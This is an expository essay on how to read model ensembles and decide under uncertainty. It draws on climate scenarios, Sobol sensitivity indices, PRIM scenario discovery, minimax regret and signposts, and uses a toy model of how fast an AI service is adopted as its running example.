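The same preprint describes a case where the runs agreed too well. In the late 1970s Song Jian, a Chinese missile scientist, met Dutch mathematicians who had adapted missile guidance equations to population. He applied their framework to Chinese data and projected that China could pass 4 billion people by 2080. Pielke credits those projections with driving the one-child policy. Song then set a target of 700 million people in 2080 and calculated the fertility path that would reach it. Pielke and his coauthors reran the model 256 times, varying eight parameters, including the initial age structure, mortality and the sex ratio at birth, and nearly every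 run ended at 700 million.

This agreement follows from the design, since the model adjusts fertility until the population reaches the 700 million target it was given. It is therefore not evidence of robustness, as it might be in an ordinary forecasting model. The informative results would have been the fertility path each run needed and whether real families would follow it. Pielke reports that current projections put China's population at just over 500 million by the end of the century.

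An error in the equations doesn't have to be large to matter. Roman Frigg and colleagues argued in 2014 that in some nonlinear systems a tiny one can ruin a probability forecast, even when the forecaster knows the starting conditions almost perfectly. A fish pond, close to an example of theirs, shows how. Let p be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The forecaster's model gives next year's value as 4p(1 − p). The real pond follows

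0.9 × 4p(1 − p) + 0.32 × p(1 − 2p² + p³)

From the same starting point, the two formulas never differ by more than about 0.005 after one year. If both start at 0.3, they still agree to within 0.001 after three years, but after ten the model gives 0.04 and the real pond has 0.35. If the forecaster had run a thousand simulations from starting values within 0.00001 of 0.3, all of them would have clustered around 0.04. She would have reported near certainty about the wrong answer, and more runs would have given the same result.

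Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied that a specially chosen system doesn't show that the problem is common. The harm from a small error in the equations depends on the system, the quantity being forecast and how far ahead the forecast extends. The pond model is excellent for the first few years. The small model is not chaotic. If its equation overstated growth by 5% every year, the forecast of 1.7 years would be about a month too short. So the errors to look for there are slow, smooth ones, such as a ceiling that nobody has reached yet.

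## What an ensemble does and does not say

After checking her runs against the record, the modeller still has to explain what the surviving runs mean. She could make any of four claims, each of which requires more to be true than the one before.

The small model's three perfect fits give different results when the yearly price fall slows from 5-fold to 2-fold. The price-only fit then takes 4.0 years to reach a 50% share, while the releases-only and attention-only fits still take 1.7 years.

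| Claim | What has to be true | In the small model |
|---|---|---|
| This outcome follows from these assumptions | The program computes what the equations say | If price explains the growth, the 50% share comes 2.3 years later |
| This outcome is possible | The run also agrees with the record, and nothing else we know rules out its assumptions | A wait of 4.0 years is possible |
| We are at least this uncertain | The runs at both ends are possible | The wait could be 1.7 years or 4.0, and the full range may be wider |
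| The share of runs is a probability | The runs cover every possibility, and someone can defend the weight on each | There is a two-in-three chance of no delay |

The first three statements in the right-hand column are reasonable, but the fourth isn't. "Two in three" comes from counting fits, and the count depends on how the modeller wrote the equation. If she merges releases and attention into a single term, only two fits remain and the chance of no delay becomes one in two. If she sweeps b evenly from 0 to 0.5, nearly every run has some delay and the chance of no delay drops to about zero. All three figures are based on the same year of data.

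### The spread as a minimum

Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, looked at 408 versions of a climate model with different values for its uncertain parameters. Depending on the version, doubling carbon dioxide changed winter rainfall around the Mediterranean by between −28% and +20%. They call such a range a "lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty". They expected further experiments to widen it, because the runs covered only some of the plausible parameter values and the model left out processes such as the carbon cycle.

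Many parameters barely affect the climate at large scales, so when modellers vary them, the runs cluster around the model they started from. A chart of results like these therefore often has a hump, which readers can easily mistake for the most likely outcome. Stainforth and colleagues hold that only the two ends of the chart are meaningful.

The spread can be read as a minimum only if the runs at both ends are possible, which is doubtful for the population projections from a predator-prey model. Stainforth and colleagues would drop a run if its result came mainly from a process the model can't represent, or if the model simulated the present much worse than the best available models do.

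A narrow spread is no evidence of certainty, because all the runs use the same equation and any fault in it, such as a missing upper limit on the share, affects them all.

Stainforth and colleagues also propose a better chart than the usual count of runs. For each outcome, it shows how closely the best-fitting run with that outcome matches the record. Here is a version for the small model with the slower price fall, using the combined error of 0.10 from the history-matching example.

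| Years to 50% | Smallest miss on the recorded year, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 1.7 to 3.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 2.7 |

For every wait from 1.7 to 3.9 years, some run fits the record perfectly, so the modeller can't use fit to rank the waits. Once she has searched thoroughly, adding runs or changing the spacing won't change the table.

### The argument against attaching probabilities

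The case for refusing to go further has four premises, and a defender of probabilities has an answer to each.

1. The number of runs near an outcome depends on how the modeller sampled. Stainforth and colleagues mention a cloud parameter that modellers can define as the speed at which ice falls or as its inverse, the time that ice stays in the cloud. The simulations are identical, but the choice changes the results of even sampling, just as it did for growth and time in the small model. The answer is that this only discredits raw counts. A modeller can choose weights deliberately, from experts' judgments for instance, and convert them correctly when she redefines a parameter.

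2. The record can't supply the weights. Nobody has observed the climate that the models simulate, so a good match to the past gives limited confidence about the future. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can check a long archive of forecasts against what happened. The answer is that this varies from one quantity to another. Evidence from ancient climates helped to narrow climate sensitivity, and a trial of different prices in different regions would help to narrow b. Stainforth and colleagues themselves have more confidence in projections of global average temperature, because simpler methods give consistent results.

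3. All the models are wrong in ways that matter. If one misses the observations by five standard errors and another by seven, Stainforth and colleagues see no point in giving the first more weight, since neither is realistic. The answer is that useful probabilities don't require a true model. Weather models are wrong too, and a discrepancy term can allow for their errors. But forecasters can estimate those errors from their archive, while for conditions that nobody has seen, the size of the discrepancy is one more guess.

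4. Expert judgment can't fill the gap. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, describe climate policy as a case of *deep uncertainty*, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. (They add disagreement about values.) Probabilities from experts may then describe the world poorly and lead people to prepare for too few outcomes. The answer is that a report can print several experts' distributions side by side. Disagreement about the weights is a poor reason to print none.

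The second and third premises are the strongest, and they apply mainly to conditions far outside the record. Even where all four premises hold, they show only that giving a probability would imply more knowledge than anyone has, and leaving it out might still do more harm than giving it.

### The IPCC's scenarios of 2000

That question divided climate researchers after the IPCC published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* in 2000. The report contained 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century, produced with six computer models. Emissions depend on population, economic development and technology. The report called predicting them accurately "virtually impossible" and assigned no scenario a likelihood.

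According to the IPCC's 2007 account, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider and a team led by John Reilly objected that without probabilities, users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all were equally likely. Reilly's team offered a 90% range of 1.1 to 4.5°C for warming between 1990 and 2100. Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper, using different methods, got 1.7 to 4.9°C. Their calculation gave equal weight to 35 of the scenarios, one of the practices Schneider had warned about.

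Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the scenarios. Others defended the omission of probabilities on procedural grounds, noting that the IPCC's lead authors for the 2001 assessment agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was accepted widely enough to pass review.

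Supporters of probabilities expected that if experts offered none, decision-makers would invent their own, politically motivated ones. Lempert and colleagues expected decision-makers to believe whichever expert probabilities suited their values. Both concerns are reasonable, but they don't settle whether experts should offer probabilities.

Some of the best evidence for Schneider's side came later. The next set of scenarios also came without probabilities. The highest was RCP8.5, named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it reaches in 2100. Many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", as if it were the future to expect without new climate policy. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that the pathway was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and that reaching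 it would generally take a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. They asked researchers to label it an unlikely worst case.

Some researchers have since tried to estimate the missing likelihoods. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compares the carbon dioxide emissions behind such scenarios with emissions from probabilistic runs of economic models. It finds SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, unlikely for the second half of the century. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and Bosetti, 2019) uses expert judgment to reach the conclusion in its title.

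The mislabelling also gave critics of climate policy an argument. In a 2025 report for the US Department of Energy, five scientists with reputations as contrarians complained that widely used scenarios had "overstated observed and likely future emission trends". Manski (2026) quotes this in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* as part of the report's case that projections exaggerate future warming.

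In this episode, people assumed a likelihood even though none was given, and many treated the top of the range as likely. But Hausfather and Peters proposed a label rather than a full probability distribution. Evidence about coal was enough to show that RCP8.5 was a poor central case, but not to put exact odds on every pathway.

### The case for stating weights

A Bayesian can go further than Schneider and argue that anyone who acts on an ensemble already uses weights. Suppose two departments of a company want to minimize expected cost, and each will lose $10 million if the AI service does half the work within three years and they haven't retrained their staff. The first retrains for $3 million, which makes sense only if the chance of the service doing that much is at least 30%. The second could retrain for $1 million but declines, which makes sense only if that chance is at most 10%.

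No single probability justifies both choices. If the second department had retrained instead of the first, the company would have been $2 million better off whether or not the service arrived in time. Leonard Savage used reasoning of this kind in 1954 to prove that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if she had a single set of probabilities and maximised expected utility.

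On this view, a modeller who declines to state weights leaves her readers to use their own unexamined weights. The IPCC reports the related argument that decision-makers who assign probabilities unaided will lack the techniques that experts use to control well-known biases. People can also criticise stated weights and check them against events. If the modeller has good reason to think b = 0.5 is much less likely than b = 0.2, she hides that knowledge by printing only "1.7 to 3.9 years".

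This argument is strong but limited. Retraining both departments makes sense at any probability from 30% to 100%, so a company that does it doesn't need to decide between 40% and 90%. Weights can also be perfectly consistent and still be badly wrong. Savage's conditions are open to dispute too, since many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, even after someone shows them that this preference violates them.

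Lempert and colleagues distinguish two uses of probabilities. One is to state a fact about the world, such as that the climate sensitivity is more likely to be 2.5°C than 4.5°C. The other is to summarise a large set of runs, as when an analyst reports that policy A beats policy B under every distribution that puts more weight on sensitivities above 3.5°C than below. This second use doesn't require one correct distribution. Lempert and colleagues warn that people tend to treat any probability distribution as a true guide to what will happen, even when the analyst meant it only as a summary.

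Recht (2026), in *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, makes a similar complaint about forecast intervals. The "95%" on such an interval depends on an "unverifiable chain of modeling decisions", and the forecaster cannot also quantify her doubts about those decisions. A Bayesian could assign probabilities to rival models, but that requires more unverifiable decisions and still leaves out models nobody thought of.

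The Bayesian argument gives decision-makers a good reason to state the weights they use, but it doesn't make those weights findings of the model. A modeller can publish a probability as her own judgment, or a named panel's, and keep it separate from the conclusions the runs support on their own.

### Bounds without weights

One middle position is to report limits without weighting the values between them. A quantity is *partially identified* when the data and credible assumptions narrow it to a set of values but not to a single one. Manski applies this idea to climate models. Researchers often average the models' forecasts, a practice nicknamed "model democracy", but he sees no compelling reason to weight the models equally. He also cites an IPCC finding that there is no universal, robust method for weighting them. In 2021 he, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio proposed that, instead of combining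 the forecasts, researchers compare policies by minimax regret, a decision rule that needs no weights.

In the small model, b is partially identified. The record and the assumption that no effect is negative limit it to between 0 and about 0.5. Under the slower price fall, whether the wait exceeds three years depends on which side of 0.38 b lies. Either side is possible, so the chance of a wait that long could be anything from 0 to 100%.

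That is honest but doesn't help the company much. Suppose a regional price trial gives a 95% confidence interval for b of 0.15 to 0.35. Because the wait always grows with b, the 95% confidence interval for the wait is 2.1 to 2.8 years. The modeller has taken the 95% from the trial data and added no probabilities of her own about where in the interval the wait lies.

When a decision rule depends on the worst case, the runs at the bounds have the most influence, even though they may have the least support. Someone who widens b's range for safety may therefore change the recommended policy without any new evidence.

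### Sets of possible outcomes

Another option is to present the runs as possibilities without assigning them probabilities. The philosopher Joel Katzav has argued that climate scientists should typically use models to show that an outcome is a real possibility and, as far as they can, how remote it is. This is weaker than a probability but still useful, because a single credible run is enough to rebut a claim that an outcome is impossible.

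The philosopher Gregor Betz has asked why anyone should think the results of climate models are possible, when the models contain assumptions that scientists know to be false.

The same objection applies to the small model, because its equation allows every customer to adopt eventually, which is probably false. This weakens the 4.0-year wait only slightly, because that result depends on customers responding mainly to price, which could be true whatever happens as the share nears 100%. A run in which the share reached 99% could not be defended this way. A modeller who calls an outcome possible therefore has to say which assumptions it depends on and why those could be true.

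In lecture slides, Stainforth calls the set of runs a "non-discountable envelope". He argues that if any of the simulations is a plausible future, then all of them are, so nobody has grounds to dismiss an outcome inside the envelope. Outcomes outside it may also be possible.

### Weights from a reference distribution

Central banks have both kinds of forecast. Federal Reserve staff write scenarios, such as a credit crunch, with an account of how each would unfold but no probability. They also produce distributions for economic growth, which have probabilities but little explanation. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, combine the two with a method they call *scenario synthesis*. (An earlier paper, *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025), also examines what happens when the set of scenarios is incomplete.)

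Let p(y) be the reference distribution for growth y, and let pⱼ(y) be the distribution under scenario j. The method forms a mixture,

f(y) = α₀p₀(y) + α₁p₁(y) + … + α_J p_J(y)

in which p₀ is the baseline forecast and the weights α are positive and add up to 1. It then chooses the weights to make f as close as possible to p. The measure of closeness is the integral of fp/(f + p), which equals 0.5 when the two distributions are identical and is smaller otherwise. A small extra term keeps any weight from falling to zero.

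Adrian and colleagues tried this on the scenarios that Federal Reserve staff wrote in December 2007, just before the financial crisis. They used two reference distributions, one from New York Fed staff that implied a 25% chance that the economy would shrink over 2008, and one from a survey of professional forecasters that implied 7%. The credit-crunch scenario got a weight of 0.24 with the first and 0.01 with the second. The entire difference came from the reference distribution, since the scenarios were the same.

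Even the 0.24 evidently reflects a limit in the method as well as the data. The method doesn't let any scenario outweigh the baseline, and the baseline, the credit crunch and two optimistic scenarios all received exactly the same weight, 0.238. A scenario with a deeper housing slump got about 0.01 with either reference, though housing was central to the crisis, because its growth forecast of 0.9% was too close to the baseline's 1.3% to improve the match.

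Adrian and colleagues therefore warn that the weights are generally not the probabilities that the scenarios will happen. They are probabilities in the special case where a single model generates the baseline, the scenarios and the reference, and the scenarios' assumptions don't overlap and together cover every possibility.

The small model's three fits don't meet those conditions. Suppose a panel of experts puts the chance that the wait exceeds three years at 40%. To match this, the modeller gives the price-only fit a weight of 0.4. The other two fits can share the remaining 0.6 in any proportion, since they predict the same wait. Adrian and colleagues dropped one of two scenarios with identical growth forecasts for this reason. But 0.4 isn't the probability that price explains all the growth, because a run with b = 0.45 also takes more than three years, and in that run something else explains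 part of the growth.

The method works better as a check on coverage. Even the best mixture of the 2007 scenarios reached only 69% on the paper's measure of overlap with the New York Fed's distribution, because none of the scenarios was severe enough. The staff could have learned this before the crisis if they had trusted that distribution. The scenarios looked too pessimistic when compared with the forecasters' survey instead.

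The paper's sample wording for policymakers is less careful than its theory. For December 2018, the paper suggests telling them that the synthesis puts "about 7%" on a financially driven recession. Most readers would take that as a probability, but the weight was 0.3% with the other reference distribution available at the time.

### Runs as explanations

The positions so far all treat runs as statements about what may happen. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, would rather use them to learn how a system works. Suppose that a model builds 20–50% more onshore wind power when a policy offsets investors' risk. They distinguish four things a modeller might report:

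- Descriptive: the model built 20–50% more wind power under the policy.
- Predictive: such policies would increase wind capacity by 20–50%.
- Prescriptive: governments should adopt them.
- Diagnostic: lower risk reduces interest rates, which makes wind farms cheaper to finance.

They argue that the first claim is only about the model, the second is unreliable, and the third goes beyond what any model can justify. The fourth is about the world, and a banker could dispute it without seeing the model.

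They argue against projections partly because past ones have a poor record. Projections made around 2000, for example, largely left out solar power. They also argue that the more uncertain inputs a system has, the less typical a run with every input at its central value becomes. With 250 independent, normally distributed inputs, there is about an even chance that at least one lands more than three standard deviations from its average.

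They take a good example from a study of nuclear plants with heat storage. In the model, such plants displaced wind farms, batteries and gas plants. The researchers found out why by looking at the hourly operation. The plants store heat in the middle of the day, when solar power is cheap, and use an oversized turbine to generate extra electricity when demand is high, which would otherwise require expensive batteries. An engineer can check this reasoning without trusting the rest of the model.

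The small model's diagnostic finding is that a slower price fall delays adoption to the extent that customers were responding to price. The modeller wrote this relationship into the equation herself, so the runs can't count as evidence for it. A company also can't learn from the finding whether to expect a delay of two months or two years. Elder and colleagues are right that a mechanism is more likely than a number to hold in other settings, but many decisions depend on size, and a real mechanism can be too weak to matter. For example, restaurant closures could in principle have stopped steel production during the lockdown, but didn't. Elder and colleagues also reject prediction too broadly, since its reliability varies with the quantity being predicted and the time horizon. They accept that their principles are idealistic and can't always be followed in practice.

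### What to print beside an ensemble

Elder and colleagues end with four checks for anyone who writes or reads a modelling study. Claims about the world should be distinct from descriptions of runs. Each claim should have an explanation that people can test without the model. The modeller should have tried to refute it, and should have limited its strength to what the remaining uncertainty allows. Along with the misreadings above, these suggest a short list of what to publish with any ensemble:

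1. The conditions on the drivers, in the same sentence as the result, so that nobody can quote one without the other.
2. The range for each unobservable parameter, where it came from, and whether the modeller chose it to contain the true value or to find where the answer changes.
3. The test against the record, including the size of miss it allows and how many runs failed.
4. The two ends of the spread, the parameter values behind each, and the parameter that accounts for most of the width.
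5. The meaning of any percentage. If it is only a share of runs, it is usually better to leave it out and print the best fit for each outcome. If it is a probability, readers need to know whose it is, what evidence supports it and how far it moves under another defensible set of weights.
6. A label for each named scenario that fits its purpose. "Worst case" and "test of a high price response" are clear, while "business as usual" implies a likelihood that somebody has to defend.
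7. Whatever the model leaves out that could change the answer, with the direction of the effect if anyone knows it.

The last item is the easiest to neglect because the program doesn't produce it. Recht argues that forecasters can put numbers on only a few sources of uncertainty, and that describing the uncertainty more fully in words would help people prepare for the forecast to fail.

For the small model, the note could read:

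If the price halves every year from now on, with seven releases a year and a fifth of public attention, the share reaches 50% in 1.7 to 3.9 years in the runs that exactly match the one year on record. Allowing for errors in the survey and the equation widens the range to 1.2–6.3 years. Most of the width of the first range comes from b, the effect of falling prices, which runs from 0 (no effect) to 0.5 (nearly all of last year's growth). The one year on record gives no reason to prefer any value in that range, so the number of runs near a date is not its probability. The equation assumes that every customer could eventually use the service. If some never will, the wait will be longer, and the share may never reach 50%. A trial of different prices in different regions would narrow the range.

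## From runs to findings and decisions

A sweep can produce thousands of runs, far more than anyone will read before making a decision. Modellers condense them mainly by measuring how much of the spread in results each unknown accounts for, or by looking for what the bad runs have in common. Choosing a plan then requires a decision rule, and only some rules need probabilities.

### How much of the spread each unknown explains

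Ilya Sobol, whose sequences spread sample points evenly, also devised a standard measure of how much an input matters. The *first-order Sobol index* of an input X for an output Y is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

The modeller holds input X at one value, averages the output Y over all combinations of the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of X. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of Y. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) interprets it as the expected reduction in variance once X is fixed. If input b has an index of 0.32, learning its value would reduce the variance of Y by 32% on average.

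In the small model, suppose the modeller draws b from 0 to 0.5, g from 0 to 0.12 and k from 0 to 4, independently and evenly. A quantity spread evenly over a range of width w has a variance of w²/12, and the variances of independent terms add up. Each unknown's share of the variance in growth G is therefore the squared width of its term divided by the sum of all three squared widths.

| Unknown | Its term in G, price falling 5-fold | Share of variance | Its term in G, price falling 2-fold | Share of variance |
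|---|---|---|---|---|
| b (price) | 0 to 0.80 | 32% | 0 to 0.35 | 8% |
| g (releases) | 0 to 0.84 | 35% | 0 to 0.84 | 48% |
| k (attention) | 0 to 0.80 | 32% | 0 to 0.80 | 44% |

The three unknowns matter about equally with the faster price fall. With the slower one, b hardly matters because it multiplies a smaller number, even though the modeller is just as uncertain about its value. A ranking of unknowns is therefore incomplete unless it states which driver scenario was used.

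The ranking also depends on the ranges. If the modeller halved the range of k, k's share under the 5-fold price fall would drop from 32% to 11%. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, tried seven ways of ranking parameters on three environmental simulators. The methods mostly agreed, and the team found the choice of ranges particularly critical. Their first ranges for a crop model produced plants with an unreasonable amount of leaf, so they narrowed the ranges and started again.

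Because G is a sum of independent terms, its three indices add up to 1. When inputs interact, the indices add up to less than 1. Suppose the price fall, c, is also uncertain, with 2-fold and 5-fold equally likely. Of the variance in price's contribution, b ln(c), b alone accounts for 61% and c alone for 29%. The other 10% comes from their interaction, since a faster price fall matters more when b is high. The *total-order index* includes such interactions, so it is 71% for b and 39% for c. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) describes it as the fraction of variance that would remain if every other input could be fixed. An input whose total-order index is close to zero can safely be fixed at any value in its range.

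All these figures come from runs that were not checked against the recorded year, and keeping only the runs that match it can reverse the ranking. Under the slower price fall, every run that reproduces the year has growth of 0.81 − 0.92b. Learning b would therefore remove all the variance, so its index rises from 8% to 100%. If the modeller draws b and g evenly and solves for k, learning either g or k would remove about a quarter of the variance, because a high value of either leaves less growth to attribute to b. The indices now add up to 150% because the inputs are no longer independent and some of the information overlaps.

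A company that trusted the 8% would pay for a study of releases when it should study b instead. The modeller should calculate the indices from the runs that pass the check, even though the theory behind them assumes independent inputs. Newman and colleagues note that the effect of discarding runs in this way is still an area of research.

### Finding the conditions in which a plan fails

*Scenario discovery* looks for the parameter values at which a decision changes, which a Sobol index doesn't show. The company that will retrain its staff only if the share reaches 50% within three years needs to know only whether b is above 0.38. *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applied scenario discovery to water management in California. Groves and Lempert ran a simulation many times and used statistics to find the scenarios that mattered most to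 the choice.

The usual algorithm is the *patient rule induction method*, or PRIM:

1. Label each run 1 if it has the outcome of interest, such as a plan failing, and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Start with a box that contains every run, so that each parameter has its full range.
3. Try cutting off a small share of the runs, say 10%, at the bottom of one parameter's range, then at the top, and do the same for every other parameter. Make the one cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box. This is *peeling*.
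4. Keep peeling until few runs remain. The result is a series of boxes, each inside the one before.
5. Pick a box and try expanding it again, as long as the proportion of failures doesn't fall. This is *pasting*.

The analyst chooses a box by two measures. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that lie inside the box, and *density* is the share of runs inside the box that are failures. Peeling usually raises density and lowers coverage. A box that restricts fewer parameters is easier to explain.

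Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert used the method in 2010 to study a proposed US requirement for renewable energy. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for an open-source modelling toolkit, repeats the analysis on their data. The requirement was especially costly in 89 of the 882 runs. The final box from peeling contained only costly runs, but it held just 45 of the 89 and restricted six parameters. An earlier box restricted four parameters and held 87 runs, 67 of them costly. One of its restrictions, on the cost of cellulosic fuel, was not statistically significant, and dropping it added eight runs, one of them costly.

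That left a box of 95 runs, 68 of them costly. The box holds 76% of all costly runs (its coverage), and 72% of the runs in it are costly (its density), compared with 10% of the full set. The requirement tends to be costly when biomass is scarce, the fallback supply is expensive and consumers barely cut their energy use as prices rise. The tutorial found no acceptable second box for the other 21 costly runs, so this description leaves about a quarter of all costly runs unexplained. The 72% is a share of runs, not the probability of high costs under those conditions.

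PRIM can also pick the wrong box, because it makes the best cut available at each step and never reconsiders it. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016) warn in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes* that such a search can get stuck on a box that no single step improves, even though a better one exists.

Small samples make things worse. With 200 runs and cuts of 5%, the first cut is based on ten runs, and after 20 cuts the next is based on fewer than four. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) shows that the boxes then depend heavily on chance. Its remedy is to train a fast statistical model on the available runs, use it to label many new points, and give those to PRIM. In tests, this reduced the number of simulation runs needed by 75% on average. As a simpler check, the EMA Workbench tutorial repeats the search on random resamples of the data. The three parameters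 in the final box appeared in all ten resamples. The cost of cellulosic fuel appeared in nine, so the case for dropping it was weaker than the significance test suggested.

Some boundaries don't fit a box. In the small model with the slower price fall, "b above 0.38" has 100% coverage and density among runs that match the record exactly. Once the modeller allows for errors in the survey and the equation, a run with b = 0.32 and no other effects takes 6.3 years, while one with b = 0.45 and strong other effects takes 2.0. The boundary is now diagonal, so no cut-off for b alone can match it.

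### From a plan's weak points to a better plan

In the spring of 1982, a British task force spent two months sailing to the Falkland Islands, which Argentina had seized. Sceptics at RAND challenged its combat modellers to predict the war, since everyone knew which forces would take part. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics could more usefully have asked whether the models could help the British decide which ships and aircraft to bring.

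*Robust decision making*, which RAND researchers developed later, starts from that kind of question. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions instead of better predictions. The parties first settle what they want to achieve, which plans are open to them, what they are unsure about and which model connects these. Analysts test a candidate plan in every run and use scenario discovery to find the conditions in which it fails. The parties then revise the plan for those conditions, and the analysts retest it. People who disagree about the future can use the method together because nobody has to accept a forecast.

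Suppose the company's first plan is to wait and see. If prices keep falling 5-fold a year, the share reaches 50% in 1.7 years in every run that matches the record, and the staff are unprepared. If the price fall slows to 2-fold a year, the plan still fails when b is below 0.38. Waiting works only if the price fall slows and customers were responding mainly to price. The company could instead write the training course now and put staff through it only if early figures show fast growth. This plan handles most of the failures, but it can also fail if the company misreads the figures.

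### Minimax regret

To choose between plans, the company needs to know what each would cost. Starting to retrain now costs $3 million. Waiting costs $10 million if the 50% share comes within three years and nothing if it comes later. The *regret* of a plan in a scenario is its cost minus the cost of the best plan for that scenario. Under *minimax regret*, the company chooses the plan whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

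| Plan | Cost if early | Cost if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain now | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The rule favours retraining, but it does not always choose the option with the lower worst-case cost. If unprepared staff cost only $5 million, the largest regret from waiting would be $2 million, and the company would wait, even though waiting would still have the higher worst-case cost.

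Minimax regret doesn't require anyone to supply probabilities, but using it can amount to assuming them. With two scenarios and two plans, each of which is best in one scenario, the rule always chooses the plan that would minimise expected cost if the scenarios were equally likely. A company with good reason to think early arrival very unlikely would be ignoring what it knows if it used this rule.

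### Which side of 30%?

If the chance of early arrival is p, waiting has an expected cost of 10p and retraining costs 3, so waiting is cheaper only if p is below 30%. A planner who minimises expected cost needs to know only whether p is above or below 30%.

The model can turn this into a question about causes. If the price fall has already slowed to 2-fold, arrival is late when b exceeds 0.38, which means that falling prices caused more than about three-quarters of last year's growth. Waiting makes sense only for someone who is more than 70% sure of that. If the slowdown is itself uncertain, waiting requires a chance above 70% that it happens *and* that b exceeds 0.38. A planner who thinks the slowdown only 60% likely can retrain without forming any view about b. (These figures use the runs that match the record exactly.)

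This approach works best when the threshold lies far from any credible estimate. If experts' estimates range from 20% to 40%, the company still has to argue about probabilities, but it now knows which ones matter to its decision.

### Who decides which scenarios count

Critics of minimax regret object that its answer depends on which scenarios the analyst includes. In the company's case, a single run can change the choice. If the modeller includes only values of b between 0.4 and 0.5, with the slower price fall, arrival is late in every run, so waiting has no regret and the rule selects it. Adding one run with b = 0.37, in which arrival is early, switches the choice to retraining.

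Adding an unlikely scenario can switch the choice back to waiting. Suppose someone adds a future in which regulators ban the service and the company has to undo the retraining, so that retraining costs 9 in all and waiting costs nothing. The largest regret from retraining is now 9, against 7 for waiting, so a company that minimizes its largest regret would wait, however unlikely the ban.

The list of plans matters in the same way. Suppose the ban is left out and a salesman offers a long contract that would earn the company $5 million if arrival is late and cost it $20 million if arrival is early. The contract's largest regret is $17 million, so it would not be chosen. But it improves the best possible result in the late scenario, which raises the largest regret from retraining to $8 million, while the largest regret from waiting stays at $7 million. Adding the contract to the list therefore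 makes waiting the recommended plan.

The evidence is mixed on how often the choice of scenarios changes the ranking of plans. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) tested different sets of scenarios on the Lake Problem, a standard exercise in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year for a century. Changing the set changed each plan's robustness score a lot but had relatively little effect on the ranking. But in an airport study the paper also describes, a fixed plan did better over a narrow range of future demand and an adaptive plan did better over a wide one. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* also found that the preferred designs for a river basin in Tanzania differed in important ways depending on which group of climate scenarios was used.

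A ranking is safe when a new scenario affects all plans about equally. The ban reverses the company's choice because it harms only one plan. An analyst can check for this by removing scenarios one at a time and adding the strongest ones that each plan's opponents propose. If the choice changes, the analyst can use the threshold argument to take account of how likely the scenario is, which minimax regret ignores. With a chance z of a ban, retraining has an expected cost of 3 + 6z. At z = 1%, the chance of early arrival that justifies retraining rises from 30% to 30.6%. If early arrival has a 40% chance, the ban would need a chance above 17% to make waiting cheaper. Regret is therefore a good way to find which scenarios a choice depends on, but a poor way to decide when one of them is very unlikely.

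### Signposts

The company may not have to decide today. A *signpost* is an observation, chosen in advance, that would show an assumption behind a plan is failing. The term comes from a planning method that RAND developed for the US Army after the Cold War. Planners list the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they proved false, then decide what to watch for and what to do if they see it.

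In the small model, a useful signpost must separate the three explanations that fit the recorded year. The share now stands at 20%, and a year from now they predict the following:

| What changes | Price alone | Releases alone | Attention alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| The yearly price fall slows to 2-fold | 26% | 36% | 36% |
| Releases halve | 36% | 27% | 36% |
| Attention halves | 36% | 36% | 27% |

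The company learns something from watching the share only if a driver changes. It can also ignore the last two rows if it is worried about a price slowdown, because distinguishing releases from attention wouldn't affect its choice. In the slowdown, the dividing line is a share of 28% after one year. A share that reaches 28% in one year and keeps growing at the same pace reaches 50% in exactly three years.

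Earlier readings are less reliable. Three months into the slowdown, the explanations predict 21% and 23%. If the survey measures any change in log-odds with a standard error of 0.08, the gap is 1.4 standard errors after three months and 5.8 after a year. Even after a year, cases near the line are hard to classify. If b is 0.35, arrival is early and the share is 29%, but the survey would put this case on the wrong side of the line more than a third of the time.

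A signpost's value depends on these errors. Suppose the company can write the training course now for $1 million, then pay another $2.5 million to put staff through it in a year if growth is fast. With a perfect signpost, this plan has the lowest expected cost if the chance of early arrival is between 13% and 80%, so people with very different estimates of that chance could all support it. If the signpost is wrong one time in five, in either direction, the range shrinks to between 23% and 43%.

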